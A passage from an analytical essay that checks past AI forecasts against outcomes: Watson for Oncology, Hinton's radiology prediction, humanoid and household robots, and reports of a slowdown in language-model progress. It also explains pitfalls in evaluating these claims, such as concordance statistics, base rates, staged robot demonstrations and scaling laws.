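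Nobody has done this for a patient's record. According to the same presentation, doctors copy and paste old notes, use inconsistent abbreviations and rarely delete problems that have gone away, so a patient's problem list often contradicts itself. In June 2013, Craig Thompson, head of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which was training Watson, described some of the resulting errors to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. Watson had trouble with the phrase "suspicious of lung cancer", which is not a diagnosis, and with family histories, where the cancer might be the father's. Language models, which IBM didn't have, have since become much better at reading such notes.

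Treatment advice was harder still. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* (2015) explains that journals and guidelines sometimes lacked the right answers, so IBM's engineers had to learn them by watching specialists work. For Watson for Oncology, the product IBM eventually sold, Sloan Kettering's doctors entered the treatments they preferred for different kinds of patients. A 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, reprinted in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the recommendations came entirely from this training. The software searched the medical literature only to supply supporting articles, and IBM had not trained it on data about which patients survived.

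Watson for Oncology resembled the expert systems of the 1980s more than its fame as a quiz champion suggested, and it was just as hard to maintain. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, told STAT that updating it had "been a struggle". The recommended treatment for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within a week, and the software couldn't keep up.

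### "Graduating from its medical residency"

The press began comparing quizzes with diagnosis almost immediately. In February 2011, the day after the quiz final, Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported that IBM and a speech-recognition company might have a medical version ready in as little as 18 months. A week later, WBUR's *'The McDonald's Rx'* (2011) presented an essay in which Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher, asked why anyone would need a doctor once software was good enough. In *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions*, Nosowitz (2011) wrote in his own voice that diagnosis "isn't really that much different from answering a trivia question". He also wrote that such products were probably a few years away and that IBM didn't intend Watson to replace a doctor's judgment.

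In February 2013, the Associated Press report *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially* (Fitzgerald, 2013) announced that Watson was "graduating from its medical residency". It also quoted an IBM manager as saying that Watson was "not making the decisions" about treatment. The announcement was premature. Four months later, Thompson told CMAJ that doctors were still training the software on hypothetical cases and would test it on actual patient files once they had finished.

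Some headlines made stronger claims than the articles' sources or writers did. A Wired article, which a blog reposted in 2016, was headlined *IBM's Watson is better at diagnosing cancer than human doctors*. In it, an executive of the insurer WellPoint claimed that Watson had diagnosed lung cancer correctly 90% of the time in tests, compared with 50% for doctors. WellPoint was about to sell Watson's lung cancer program, which Fitzgerald described as a tool for choosing treatments. The Atlantic called its 2013 cover story "The Robot Will See You Now", but its author told Marketplace (2013) that he didn't expect the future to look quite that robotic.

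Two forecasts from the doctors involved included dates. Kris expected Watson to be fully trained and ready to assist his colleagues in late 2013, according to BINUS University's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*. By his own later account to STAT, that was years too early. Thompson found it hard to imagine that most physicians wouldn't be using "some form of this technology" by 2023. That forecast failed if he meant Watson, but it is too vague to score if any medical software with some AI in it counts.

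### The audit in Texas

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012, for a separate system that would recommend treatments and match patients with clinical trials. When MD Anderson and IBM presented the project to reporters in October 2013, The Texas Tribune (2013) wrote that Watson "has a new problem to solve: cancer". Ars Technica reported that MD Anderson had paid IBM about $39 million and the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers nearly $23 million by September 2016. No doctor had used the system in routine care by then, and IBM had ended its support.

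The University of Texas audit that revealed this is weaker evidence against Watson than the sums suggest. The auditors examined contracts, invoices and approvals. They warned readers not to take their results as an opinion on the system's "functional capabilities", according to McCallion (2017), in *Big Data news*. Hospital staff told them that pilot tests on lung cancer had reached nearly 90% accuracy. But *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the auditors' finding that those pilots had used the hospital's old records software. MD Anderson then switched to a new system, and nobody adapted Watson to it.

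Lynda Chin, who had led the project, described deeper problems to STAT. She said that teaching a machine to read a record was "a lot harder than anyone thought", and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient respond to which drugs. Chin had reason to blame the technology, since the auditors had criticized her management, but the difficulties she described match those Thompson had reported from New York.

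### What agreement with doctors can show

STAT's reporters found that IBM had not run a clinical trial of Watson for Oncology or let outside scientists test it. Most of the research measured how often doctors' treatment choices matched Watson's. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine such studies from China, India and South Korea. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". The doctors' choice fell into one of the first two groups for 81.5% of patients, but into "recommended" for 52.7%. A program can score well when both groups count as a match just by listing many treatments as "for consideration".

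Watson's agreement with doctors varied from hospital to hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reported 91% agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reported 66.9% for 175 patients. A Danish hospital found about 33% agreement and decided not to buy the product. Doctors there thought it relied too much on American studies.

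Even high agreement with doctors is weak evidence that a program's advice is good. Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 patients out of 100, and a program agrees with them about 80 patients. The program could be right about all 100 if the 20 disagreements are the cases the doctors got wrong, but it is right about only 60 if they are all cases the doctors got right. The press often missed this. Next Avenue's *Could a Computer Be Better Than Your Doctor?* repeated a New York Times report that Watson had matched oncologists' recommendations in 99% of 1,000 cases, and presented the figure as a measure of "just how good Watson is at playing doctor".

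Comparing survival would be more useful, but it is easy to get wrong. In the study of 175 patients, agreement was 87.5% for the earliest stage of cancer and 47.1% for the most advanced. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice would therefore tend to live longer even if the advice were worthless, so researchers would need to adjust for stage. A trial could avoid the problem by randomly assigning some doctors to use the program.

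Watson may have helped most where there were no specialists. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no oncologists, general doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time, STAT reported. This was a real use, but a much smaller one than the press had forecast. In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect", according to Advisory Board (2018). IBM said at the time that 230 hospitals used the product.

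In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion. According to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*, IBM had spent $4 billion buying health-data companies.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the others on stage, including the AI researchers Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object.

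Gans separates the prediction (that software will do better) from the advice (stop training people). Journalists mostly merged the two, and the forecast became stronger as they repeated it. A young doctor wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that Hinton had predicted "my job would be obsolete by now". *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, described it as a forecast that AI would do everything radiologists do. In Fortune's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described it as a forecast that AI would soon "kill the radiology profession". Hinton had said none of this outright, but his advice and his comparison of radiologists to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff both implied that the job was finished.

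Some researchers blame their own colleagues for such claims. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick, 2020) reports interviews with 18 people who used AI in health research, 13 of whom brought up exaggeration in public accounts of the technology. One complained that computer scientists almost seemed to be telling doctors, "we are going to replace you".

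Both of Hinton's dates have now passed, so each part of the forecast can be scored twice.

| Part of the forecast | By late 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software beats radiologists on a single image task | True for some tasks | True for some tasks |
| Software does better in prospective trials | Not shown | Shown for radiologists using software, not for software replacing them |
| Hospitals need fewer radiologists | False | False |
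| Training can stop | False | False |

On single tasks, Hinton's forecast was at most a few years too early, and arguably right. In January 2020, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their network had outperformed all six radiologists it was compared with on 500 sets of mammograms (breast X-rays).

In a *prospective* trial, researchers enroll patients first and then follow what happens, which is a harder test than scoring stored images. The best-known example is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software rated the risk of cancer, and usually only one radiologist read the low-risk images. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings. In early 2026 the researchers reported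 that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group. This is strong evidence that the software helps, but a radiologist still looked at every woman's images, so the trial didn't test whether software does better alone.

The forecast was least accurate about jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open posts, about a fifth of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025. American programs offered about 1,200 places for new radiology trainees that year, a record. The American College of Radiology expects the workforce to keep growing until 2055, according to the 2025 New York Times article *A.I. Was Coming for Radiologists’ Jobs. So Far, They’re Just More Efficient*.

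### Between the test and the hospital

The gap exists partly because each program does a narrow task. A hospital that buys software to find pneumonia on chest X-rays still needs somebody to check them for other problems, such as broken ribs. In 2021, about five years after Hinton's talk, SIIM, a society for specialists in medical imaging software, wrote that the number of AI products was rising but that fully autonomous AI still needed much more work.

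Data also change between the laboratory and the clinic. If a test set contains equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and a program classifies 90% of each group correctly, nine in ten of its alarms are genuine. In a screening clinic where 100 of 10,000 patients are sick, the same program catches 90 of the sick patients but also raises 990 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve is genuine. The scanners may differ too. If the training images of the sickest patients came from portable machines, the network may have learned to treat signs of a portable machine as signs of disease, and it would do badly in a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

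Payment and liability rules would keep radiologists at work even if the software were perfect. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if software working alone missed a tumor.

The rest of the job matters as well. Radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, the economist who estimated their numbers, argues that when software takes over part of a complex job, people spend more time on the other parts, so the job survives until software can do all of it. That explains why an occupation survives but not how many people it employs, which depends on a sum:

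radiologists needed = number of scans × hours of work per scan ÷ hours each radiologist works

Suppose reading images takes half of a radiologist's time and software cuts that time by 20%. The work per scan falls by 10%. If scans rise by 25%, the hospital needs 12.5% more radiologists (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125). If the software did all the reading and the other tasks stayed the same, the hospital would need 37.5% fewer radiologists, even with 25% more scans. So far the tools are closer to the first case. One saves a Mayo Clinic radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), while another saves close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of reports. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans faster and cheaper to produce.

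### Was Hinton wrong only about the date?

Hinton's defenders can point out that he said deep learning would do better than radiologists and gave no forecast of how many would have jobs. If the law requires a doctor to sign every report, the number of doctors employed doesn't measure whether software reads images better than they do. Software beat radiologists on some tasks within four years, and the Swedish trial shows that it can remove a large share of the reading without missing more cancers. Because trials take years and hospitals adopt new methods slowly, even a correct forecast of capability would look wrong for some time.

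Hinton now takes roughly this position. AuntMinnie reported that he told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. A commenter on *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* had proposed testing whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, also setting aside any legal requirement for a doctor. Deep learning can't do that, but the test includes hands-on procedures, which Hinton says he never had in mind.

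The defense works reasonably well for reading images, but Hinton has changed more than the date. In 2016 he expected AI to outdo radiologists, and The Decoder reports that he now expects it to make them more efficient and more accurate. The defense doesn't work at all for his advice. Training a radiologist takes five or six years, so a doctor who ignored him and started in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021 or 2022, and would now be working in a field with thousands of unfilled posts.

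## Humanoid and household robots since 2000

A household robot has to move around a room and handle objects, unlike software that reads X-rays, which needs only the images. Since 2000, newspapers and magazines have forecast both simple machines for single chores and humanoids, robots with a roughly human body that could take over housework in general. The simple machines have sold in the tens of millions. Humanoids were only beginning to reach homes in 2026, and people controlled them remotely for at least some of the work.

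### ASIMO

Honda presented ASIMO, a walking robot the size of a child, in Tokyo in November 2000. Honda (2000) hoped to create "a partner for people" and had chosen the robot's height so that it could reach light switches and doorknobs. The company gave no date for a robot that would do housework, but some coverage made one sound close. The Japan Times (2001) reported growing expectations that engineers could develop such humanoids to do household chores. Kids Web Japan's *ASIMO Puts His Best Foot Forward* (2002) told children that Honda had wanted a robot that could live and work alongside people, and that "now their dreams have finally come true". It also gave ASIMO's top speed as 1.6 kilometers an hour and mentioned its trouble with stairs.

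In 2008 a Honda spokeswoman told Computerworld that ASIMO would "someday" help people in their homes, a forecast that can't be scored because it has no date. In *Next generation*, a 2014 interview in Wallpaper*, the project's senior chief engineer, Satoshi Shigemi, said a mass-produced robot for every household was 10 to 20 years away, or between 2024 and 2034. The year 2024 has passed without one. His interviewer expected such robots to remain science fiction for "a few more generations".

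ASIMO also looked more independent in demonstrations than it was. Honda (2011) announced that a new model could "now continue moving without being controlled by an operator", which suggests that earlier models had needed one. By the time Honda retired the robot in 2022, all the ASIMOs together had walked 7,907 kilometers, according to Honda's *What We Learned From ASIMO*, while Shakey had probably covered less than one. Honda's engineers had asked themselves what would happen if the robot fell where children were standing, and the company concluded that an autonomous two-legged robot still needed long-term research before it could live among people.

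### Gates and the robot vacuum

Gates (2007) revived the comparison with early personal computers that had misled forecasters of home robots in the 1980s. In *A Robot in Every Home*, published in Scientific American in January 2007, the Microsoft chairman argued that robotics was developing much as the computer business had 30 years before. He expected most home robots to be specialized devices for particular chores, not humanoids. In the Guardian, Randerson (2007) described a grander future. *Gates says day of the home-help robot is near* opened with an office worker whose robots have done the washing and ironing, while a "chefbot" prepares sushi and a "companionbot" helps her elderly mother out of bed.

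Gates also repeated other people's forecasts for specific years, which Econlib (2006) quoted. The International Federation of Robotics expected another seven million personal robots by 2008, in addition to the two million already in use. South Korea's information ministry hoped for a robot in every home by 2013, and a Japanese trade association predicted that the personal robot industry would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. However, United Press International's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) gave the Korean ministry's target as 2020 and described a planned trial in 1,000 households. The wheeled robots were to clean, read to children and identify visitors, and users would control half of them by cell phone.

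Gates was right about the kind of robot people would buy. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. A robot vacuum avoids nearly everything that makes housework hard for a machine. It stays on one floor and doesn't have to pick up objects. If it misses a patch, it can clean it on its next run, and it is too light to hurt anyone it bumps into.

### Promises of a general-purpose humanoid

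In August 2021 Elon Musk said that Tesla would probably have a prototype humanoid the next year, and in September 2022 it showed one that walked. In July 2024 he forecast that "genuinely useful" robots would be working inside Tesla in 2025, and he hoped for high production for other companies in 2026. Fortune (2026) cites a count of more than 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, at most a few hundred of them Tesla's. The news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Tesla had only just begun making production-quality units in October 2026.

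| Forecast | Voice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million more personal robots by 2008 | Industry federation, cited by Gates | Too high: about 5 million more |
| A robot in every South Korean home by 2013, later 2020 | Government | False on both dates |
| Personal robots worth over $50 billion a year by 2025 | Trade association, cited by Gates | Almost certainly false |
| A Tesla prototype in 2022 | Company | True |
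| Useful humanoids at work inside Tesla in 2025 | Company | Doubtful |
| High production of Tesla humanoids for other companies in 2026 | Company | False |
| About 28,000 Chinese humanoid sales in 2026 | Bank, in Fortune | Probably too low |

The $50 billion forecast is easy to reject without an exact figure for 2025. At $500 each, it would require sales of 100 million robots a year, nearly twice as many as iRobot has sold in its history.

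The last forecast, by Morgan Stanley, was too low. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Chinese companies made over 97% of those shipped in the first half, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). If the bank meant sales by Chinese makers, those makers had probably passed its full-year figure by September.

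Some company forecasts far exceed even this growth. The Chinese maker Agibot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). It had shipped about 9,700 humanoids by the end of June, so it will very likely miss its target unless that figure includes other kinds of robot. Brooks cites a chief executive who said that humanoids would be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Even if every robot went to an American home, shipments would have to grow 3.7-fold every year for four years from the roughly 50,000 expected worldwide in 2026.

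The press has also reported doubts. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Even the Companies Making Humanoid Robots Think They're Overhyped". In the article, which Brooks quotes, the head of a robot startup compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

### What the shipped robots do

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots exist. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide, while TechNode reported 19,100. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000.

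The counts differ even more on what the robots are used for. Counterpoint Research put entertainment, research and data collection at over 60% of shipments, manufacturing at 13% and warehouses at 5%. Those shares would mean about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses in six months. TechNode gave more than 70% for industrial and commercial uses, but a robot that greets customers in a shop could count as commercial. An HSBC analyst estimated that factories account for about half of Chinese demand. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, thought only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor newsletter from Nexithon Technologies, reports both estimates.

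The best-documented job for a humanoid robot is at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) there since 2024, and Agility lists three robots at GXO. If three robots had worked 250 days a year for two years, each would have moved about 67 totes a day. A person moving one tote a minute would move that many in just over an hour. The robots may have worked only part of the time, but neither company has published their hours. GXO's chief executive said the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362.

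Some factory trials look better. Nexithon Technologies also reports that a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, and cut the time for one step in making seat belts from 18 seconds to 12.9 seconds. An error-free trial does not rule out occasional errors. A robot that averaged three errors per eight-hour shift, or about one in every 760 tasks, would still have about a 5% chance of getting through such a shift without one.

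Home robots are at an earlier stage. 1X's NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected it to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with operators controlling it at first, which raised doubts about privacy. In October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that the robot was already on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking deposits for a competitor that still needs a major redesign and that it plans to deliver in 2028 or later.

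It is unknown how much of their work humanoid robots do by themselves. According to Nexithon Technologies, no company publishes the share of tasks that need a person.

### Why running came before washing up

In June 2015, DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks based on a disaster at an industrial plant, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall and climbing stairs. People controlled the robots remotely, over a connection that the organizers deliberately made unreliable. Three teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, and the other two took 50:26 and 55:15. The winning robot knelt and rolled on wheels where the floor was flat. Many of the other robots fell, some of them at the door.

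Ten years later, a humanoid won a half marathon for robots in Beijing in 2 hours and 40 minutes. In April 2026 the winner finished in about 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance. Handling objects has improved much more slowly. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household chores, the winning program scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Brooks sees good progress in suction grippers, which pick packages from jumbled piles, but very little in robot hands with fingers.

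A walking robot touches its surroundings mostly with its feet, and the floor is usually hard. The robot's weight and shape are known, and sensors in its joints and body measure its posture. Engineers can therefore simulate walking well enough to train a program on a computer, where falls do no damage. In one day, 4,000 simulated robots practicing at normal speed gain 11 years of experience. Engineers vary the simulated weight and friction between attempts so that the program will also work on a real robot, which never quite matches the simulation.

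Hands have to deal with forces that a camera can't see. Suppose a robot holds a glass of mass *m* between two fingers. To stop it from slipping, each finger must press with a force of at least

*N* = *mg*/(2*μ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures the friction between finger and glass. For a 300-gram glass, that is about 3 newtons if the glass is dry (*μ* = 0.5) and more than 7 if it is wet (*μ* = 0.2). A person feels the glass begin to slide and tightens their grip. A robot without a sense of touch has to choose one force in advance, and may drop the wet glass or break a thin one. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that 1X has given NEO's hands touch sensing and force control, but that the robot still needs reliable software to use them for everyday chores.

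Training data is also expensive. Developers of language models could start with text already on the internet, but there was no comparable record of the forces in a hand washing dishes, so companies pay people to steer robots through such tasks and record the results. If 100 operators each record 1,500 usable hours a year, they will need almost seven years to record a million hours. Training centers buy humanoids to produce this data, which accounts for some of the shipments.

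Homes vary far more than running tracks or production lines. Brooks points out that four-year-olds can open doors with handles they have never seen before, and that a towel on the floor is a slipping hazard for a robot. Safety rules add another difficulty, because the red button that cuts power to an industrial robot could make a balancing robot fall on somebody. Lighter robots do less damage, but they aren't strong enough to support an elderly person. These obstacles help explain why forecasts about physical technologies were less accurate than those about information technologies in Kott and Perconti's study.

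### How a robot video can mislead

The simplest way to make a robot look more capable than it is is *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Tesla's robot folding a shirt, but added that it could not yet do this autonomously. Few companies are so explicit. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten recent videos from several makers. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous. One had a partial label, five had none, and the site could not check the last. A missing label doesn't prove that a person was controlling the robot. However, Brooks writes that companies release videos of robots handling objects autonomously but use teleoperation whenever they demonstrate this in person.

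Editors of robot videos can speed up footage of a slow robot, or cut the moment when an engineer puts a dropped cup back on the table. The room may also be unusually easy for a robot to work in. Brooks calls many of these videos "humanoid theater" because the homes in them are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

Even an uncut video in a real kitchen may show the one attempt that worked, because the company can film several and publish the best. A robot that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

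In an October 2026 video, the Chinese company Unitree showed its H2-X robot fighting off an intruder and lifting a car off a trapped person. According to *Media Monitor*, the video does not show whether an operator was controlling the robot. Unitree advertised about eight hours of endurance, but the caption described this as standing time.

A reporter can ask:

- Was anyone controlling the robot or ready to take over, and how often did they?
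- Is the video uncut and at normal speed?
- How many attempts did the robot make, and how many failed?
- Had it practiced in this room or with these objects?
- Can I move the objects, or bring my own?
- How long does the battery last while the robot is working?
- At a customer's site, how many robots worked for how many hours, and what did they get done?

### Brooks on hands, homes and care

Brooks's 2018 forecasts for household robots were cautious, and he now thinks that several were too optimistic.

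| Brooks's forecast | Date | His verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet; product dates "in real danger" |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Still open; very slow progress |
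| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Marked correct 18 months early |

Brooks uses "in real danger" to mean that the home-navigation products probably won't arrive in 2030 or 2035, though his scorecard would still count these "no earlier than" dates as correct. His early prediction about elderly care looks likely to hold. As of mid-2026, he had seen no demonstration that worked repeatedly for any of the tasks.

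Brooks's newer forecast is that usable robot dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has relevant experience, since his former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots with a humanoid upper body to factories. He also sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids for warehouse work. He allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so the forecast needs a test, such as whether a robot can wash and put away the dishes in ten unfamiliar kitchens, without human help and in no more than twice the time a person takes.

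### The case for a shorter timetable

Companies that expect faster progress rely on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. Engineers don't have to write a separate program for every object, and practice on one task may help with another. Counterpoint Research says newer versions also predict what will happen next, cope better with changing surroundings, and adapt to new tasks from few or no examples.

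Supporters can also argue that remote operators are needed only temporarily. Each time a person steers a robot through a chore, the company gets another recording to train on, and these recordings could eventually let the robots work on their own. Brooks replies that the companies are collecting the wrong data, because their training methods ignore forces and inertia and treat robots as "apps with legs and arms". His objection is strongest against training on video alone and weaker against robots whose hands can record touch.

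The supporters' best evidence comes from a 2025 test in unfamiliar homes. Researchers at the company Physical Intelligence tried a model called π0.5 on two-armed wheeled robots, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms that weren't in the training data. Performance improved as the researchers added homes to the training set. With about 100 homes, it came close to that of a version trained in the test homes. The variety of homes may therefore be a smaller obstacle than Brooks expects, at least for tidying up. But these robots didn't have to climb stairs or support a person's weight.

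Agibot's first factory workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took one to two weeks. But repeating a setup is much easier than learning a new job. Factories can also make their workstations alike, while a company that sells home robots has to cope with a different kitchen for almost every customer.

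## Language models and reports of a slowdown

Unlike household robots, language models had a huge stock of ready-made examples to learn from. Chatbots built on these models reached a mass audience in late 2022 and improved so quickly that people began arguing about when progress would stop. Between 2022 and 2025, several publications reported that progress was slowing. Some of these reports were accurate about one training method, but other writers often repeated them as if they applied to AI as a whole.

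### Training and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. In *pre-training*, the network processes an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, the computer adjusts the network's internal numbers, or *parameters*, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *training loss* measures how wrong the predictions are. If the model gave the right token a probability of *p*, the loss for that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. In *post-training*, developers refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that a program can check.

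A *scaling law* predicts the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that it fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Each gain therefore takes far more computing power than the last even when the scaling law holds perfectly, so the growing need for computing power is not, on its own, evidence that progress is slower than the law predicts.

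The curve is an observed pattern that might not continue. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that developers who quadruple their computing power should double both the size of the model and the amount of training text. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* points out that the researchers had tested models of up to 16 billion parameters and had no theory showing that the pattern would continue in larger ones.

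A scaling law also does not predict when a model will be able to do a particular task. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve the problem 0.5% of the time. A model with 98% accuracy per step will solve it 36% of the time, and one with 99.8% accuracy will solve it about 90% of the time. Someone who tested only the first model would probably have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

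### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 Nautilus essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and founder of two AI companies, made a more tentative claim than its title. Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". He cited research on models larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, in which increases in size had begun to bring smaller improvements in toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that scaling laws might not hold forever.

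Marcus's examples were real failures. When he and a colleague described someone absentmindedly adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. In a 2021 contest based on the dungeon game NetHack, a program built on hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. Marcus wanted hybrids of the two approaches, which he said he had spent his career lobbying for.

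OpenAI released ChatGPT less than nine months after the essay and GPT-4 a year after. Even Cal Newport, who later argued that progress had slowed, said that GPT-4 "fell right on" the predicted curve. The essay was therefore at least one generation of models too early as a warning that scaling would soon stop producing gains.

Marcus now describes the essay's purpose differently. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), another name for human-level AI. The essay does discuss general intelligence, and nobody has refuted it on that reading. But the passage about diminishing returns concerned specific abilities, including reasoning, that improved greatly in later models. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus wrote that he "would absolutely raise the same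 concerns".

His case for hybrids has proved more accurate than the claim in his title. Language models now often write and run ordinary programs to do arithmetic or look things up, and symbolic proof checkers verify some of the mathematical proofs they produce. These systems are hybrids in a loose sense, although the neural network still determines which programs to run.

In the essay, Marcus also mocked an optimistic 2021 forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that within five years computer programs that could think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Marcus compared this to IBM's claims for Watson. By 2026 chatbots were doing both for anyone who asked, though they made mistakes. The claim that the programs would be able to think can't be scored without a test for thinking.

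### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that improvement in the "basic building blocks" of AI products appeared to be slowing. The headline referred only to "'GPT' AI", and The Information also reported that OpenAI was working on new techniques to make up for the slowdown.

Bloomberg then reported problems at three companies, in an article that NDTV republished. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had fallen short on coding questions unlike those in its training. Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. Bloomberg also reported that the companies were running out of good new text to train on. It quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who was betting that the scaling laws would keep holding but admitted he couldn't be sure.

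The Reuters report *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) had the most authoritative source. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He did not say that AI itself had plateaued. "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever," he said.

Hu and Tong also described *test-time compute*, which companies hoped would replace bigger pre-training runs. With this approach, a model uses more computing power while answering, for instance by generating several solutions and choosing the best. If a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts and a program can recognize a correct solution, 60 independent attempts give it a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding one. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before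 it answers. Reuters and Bloomberg both mentioned o1 in the articles that reported the disappointments, so their readers also had the main reason to doubt a general slowdown.

Other writers described a slowdown without those limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened with the claim that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling". Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, saw mounting evidence that an era of "explosive, exponential AI growth" might be ending. Bloomberg Businessweek ran the headline *AI Giants Seek New Tactics Now That ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Is Gone* (2024), although Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, had said in October that the company saw "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in improving models like o1.

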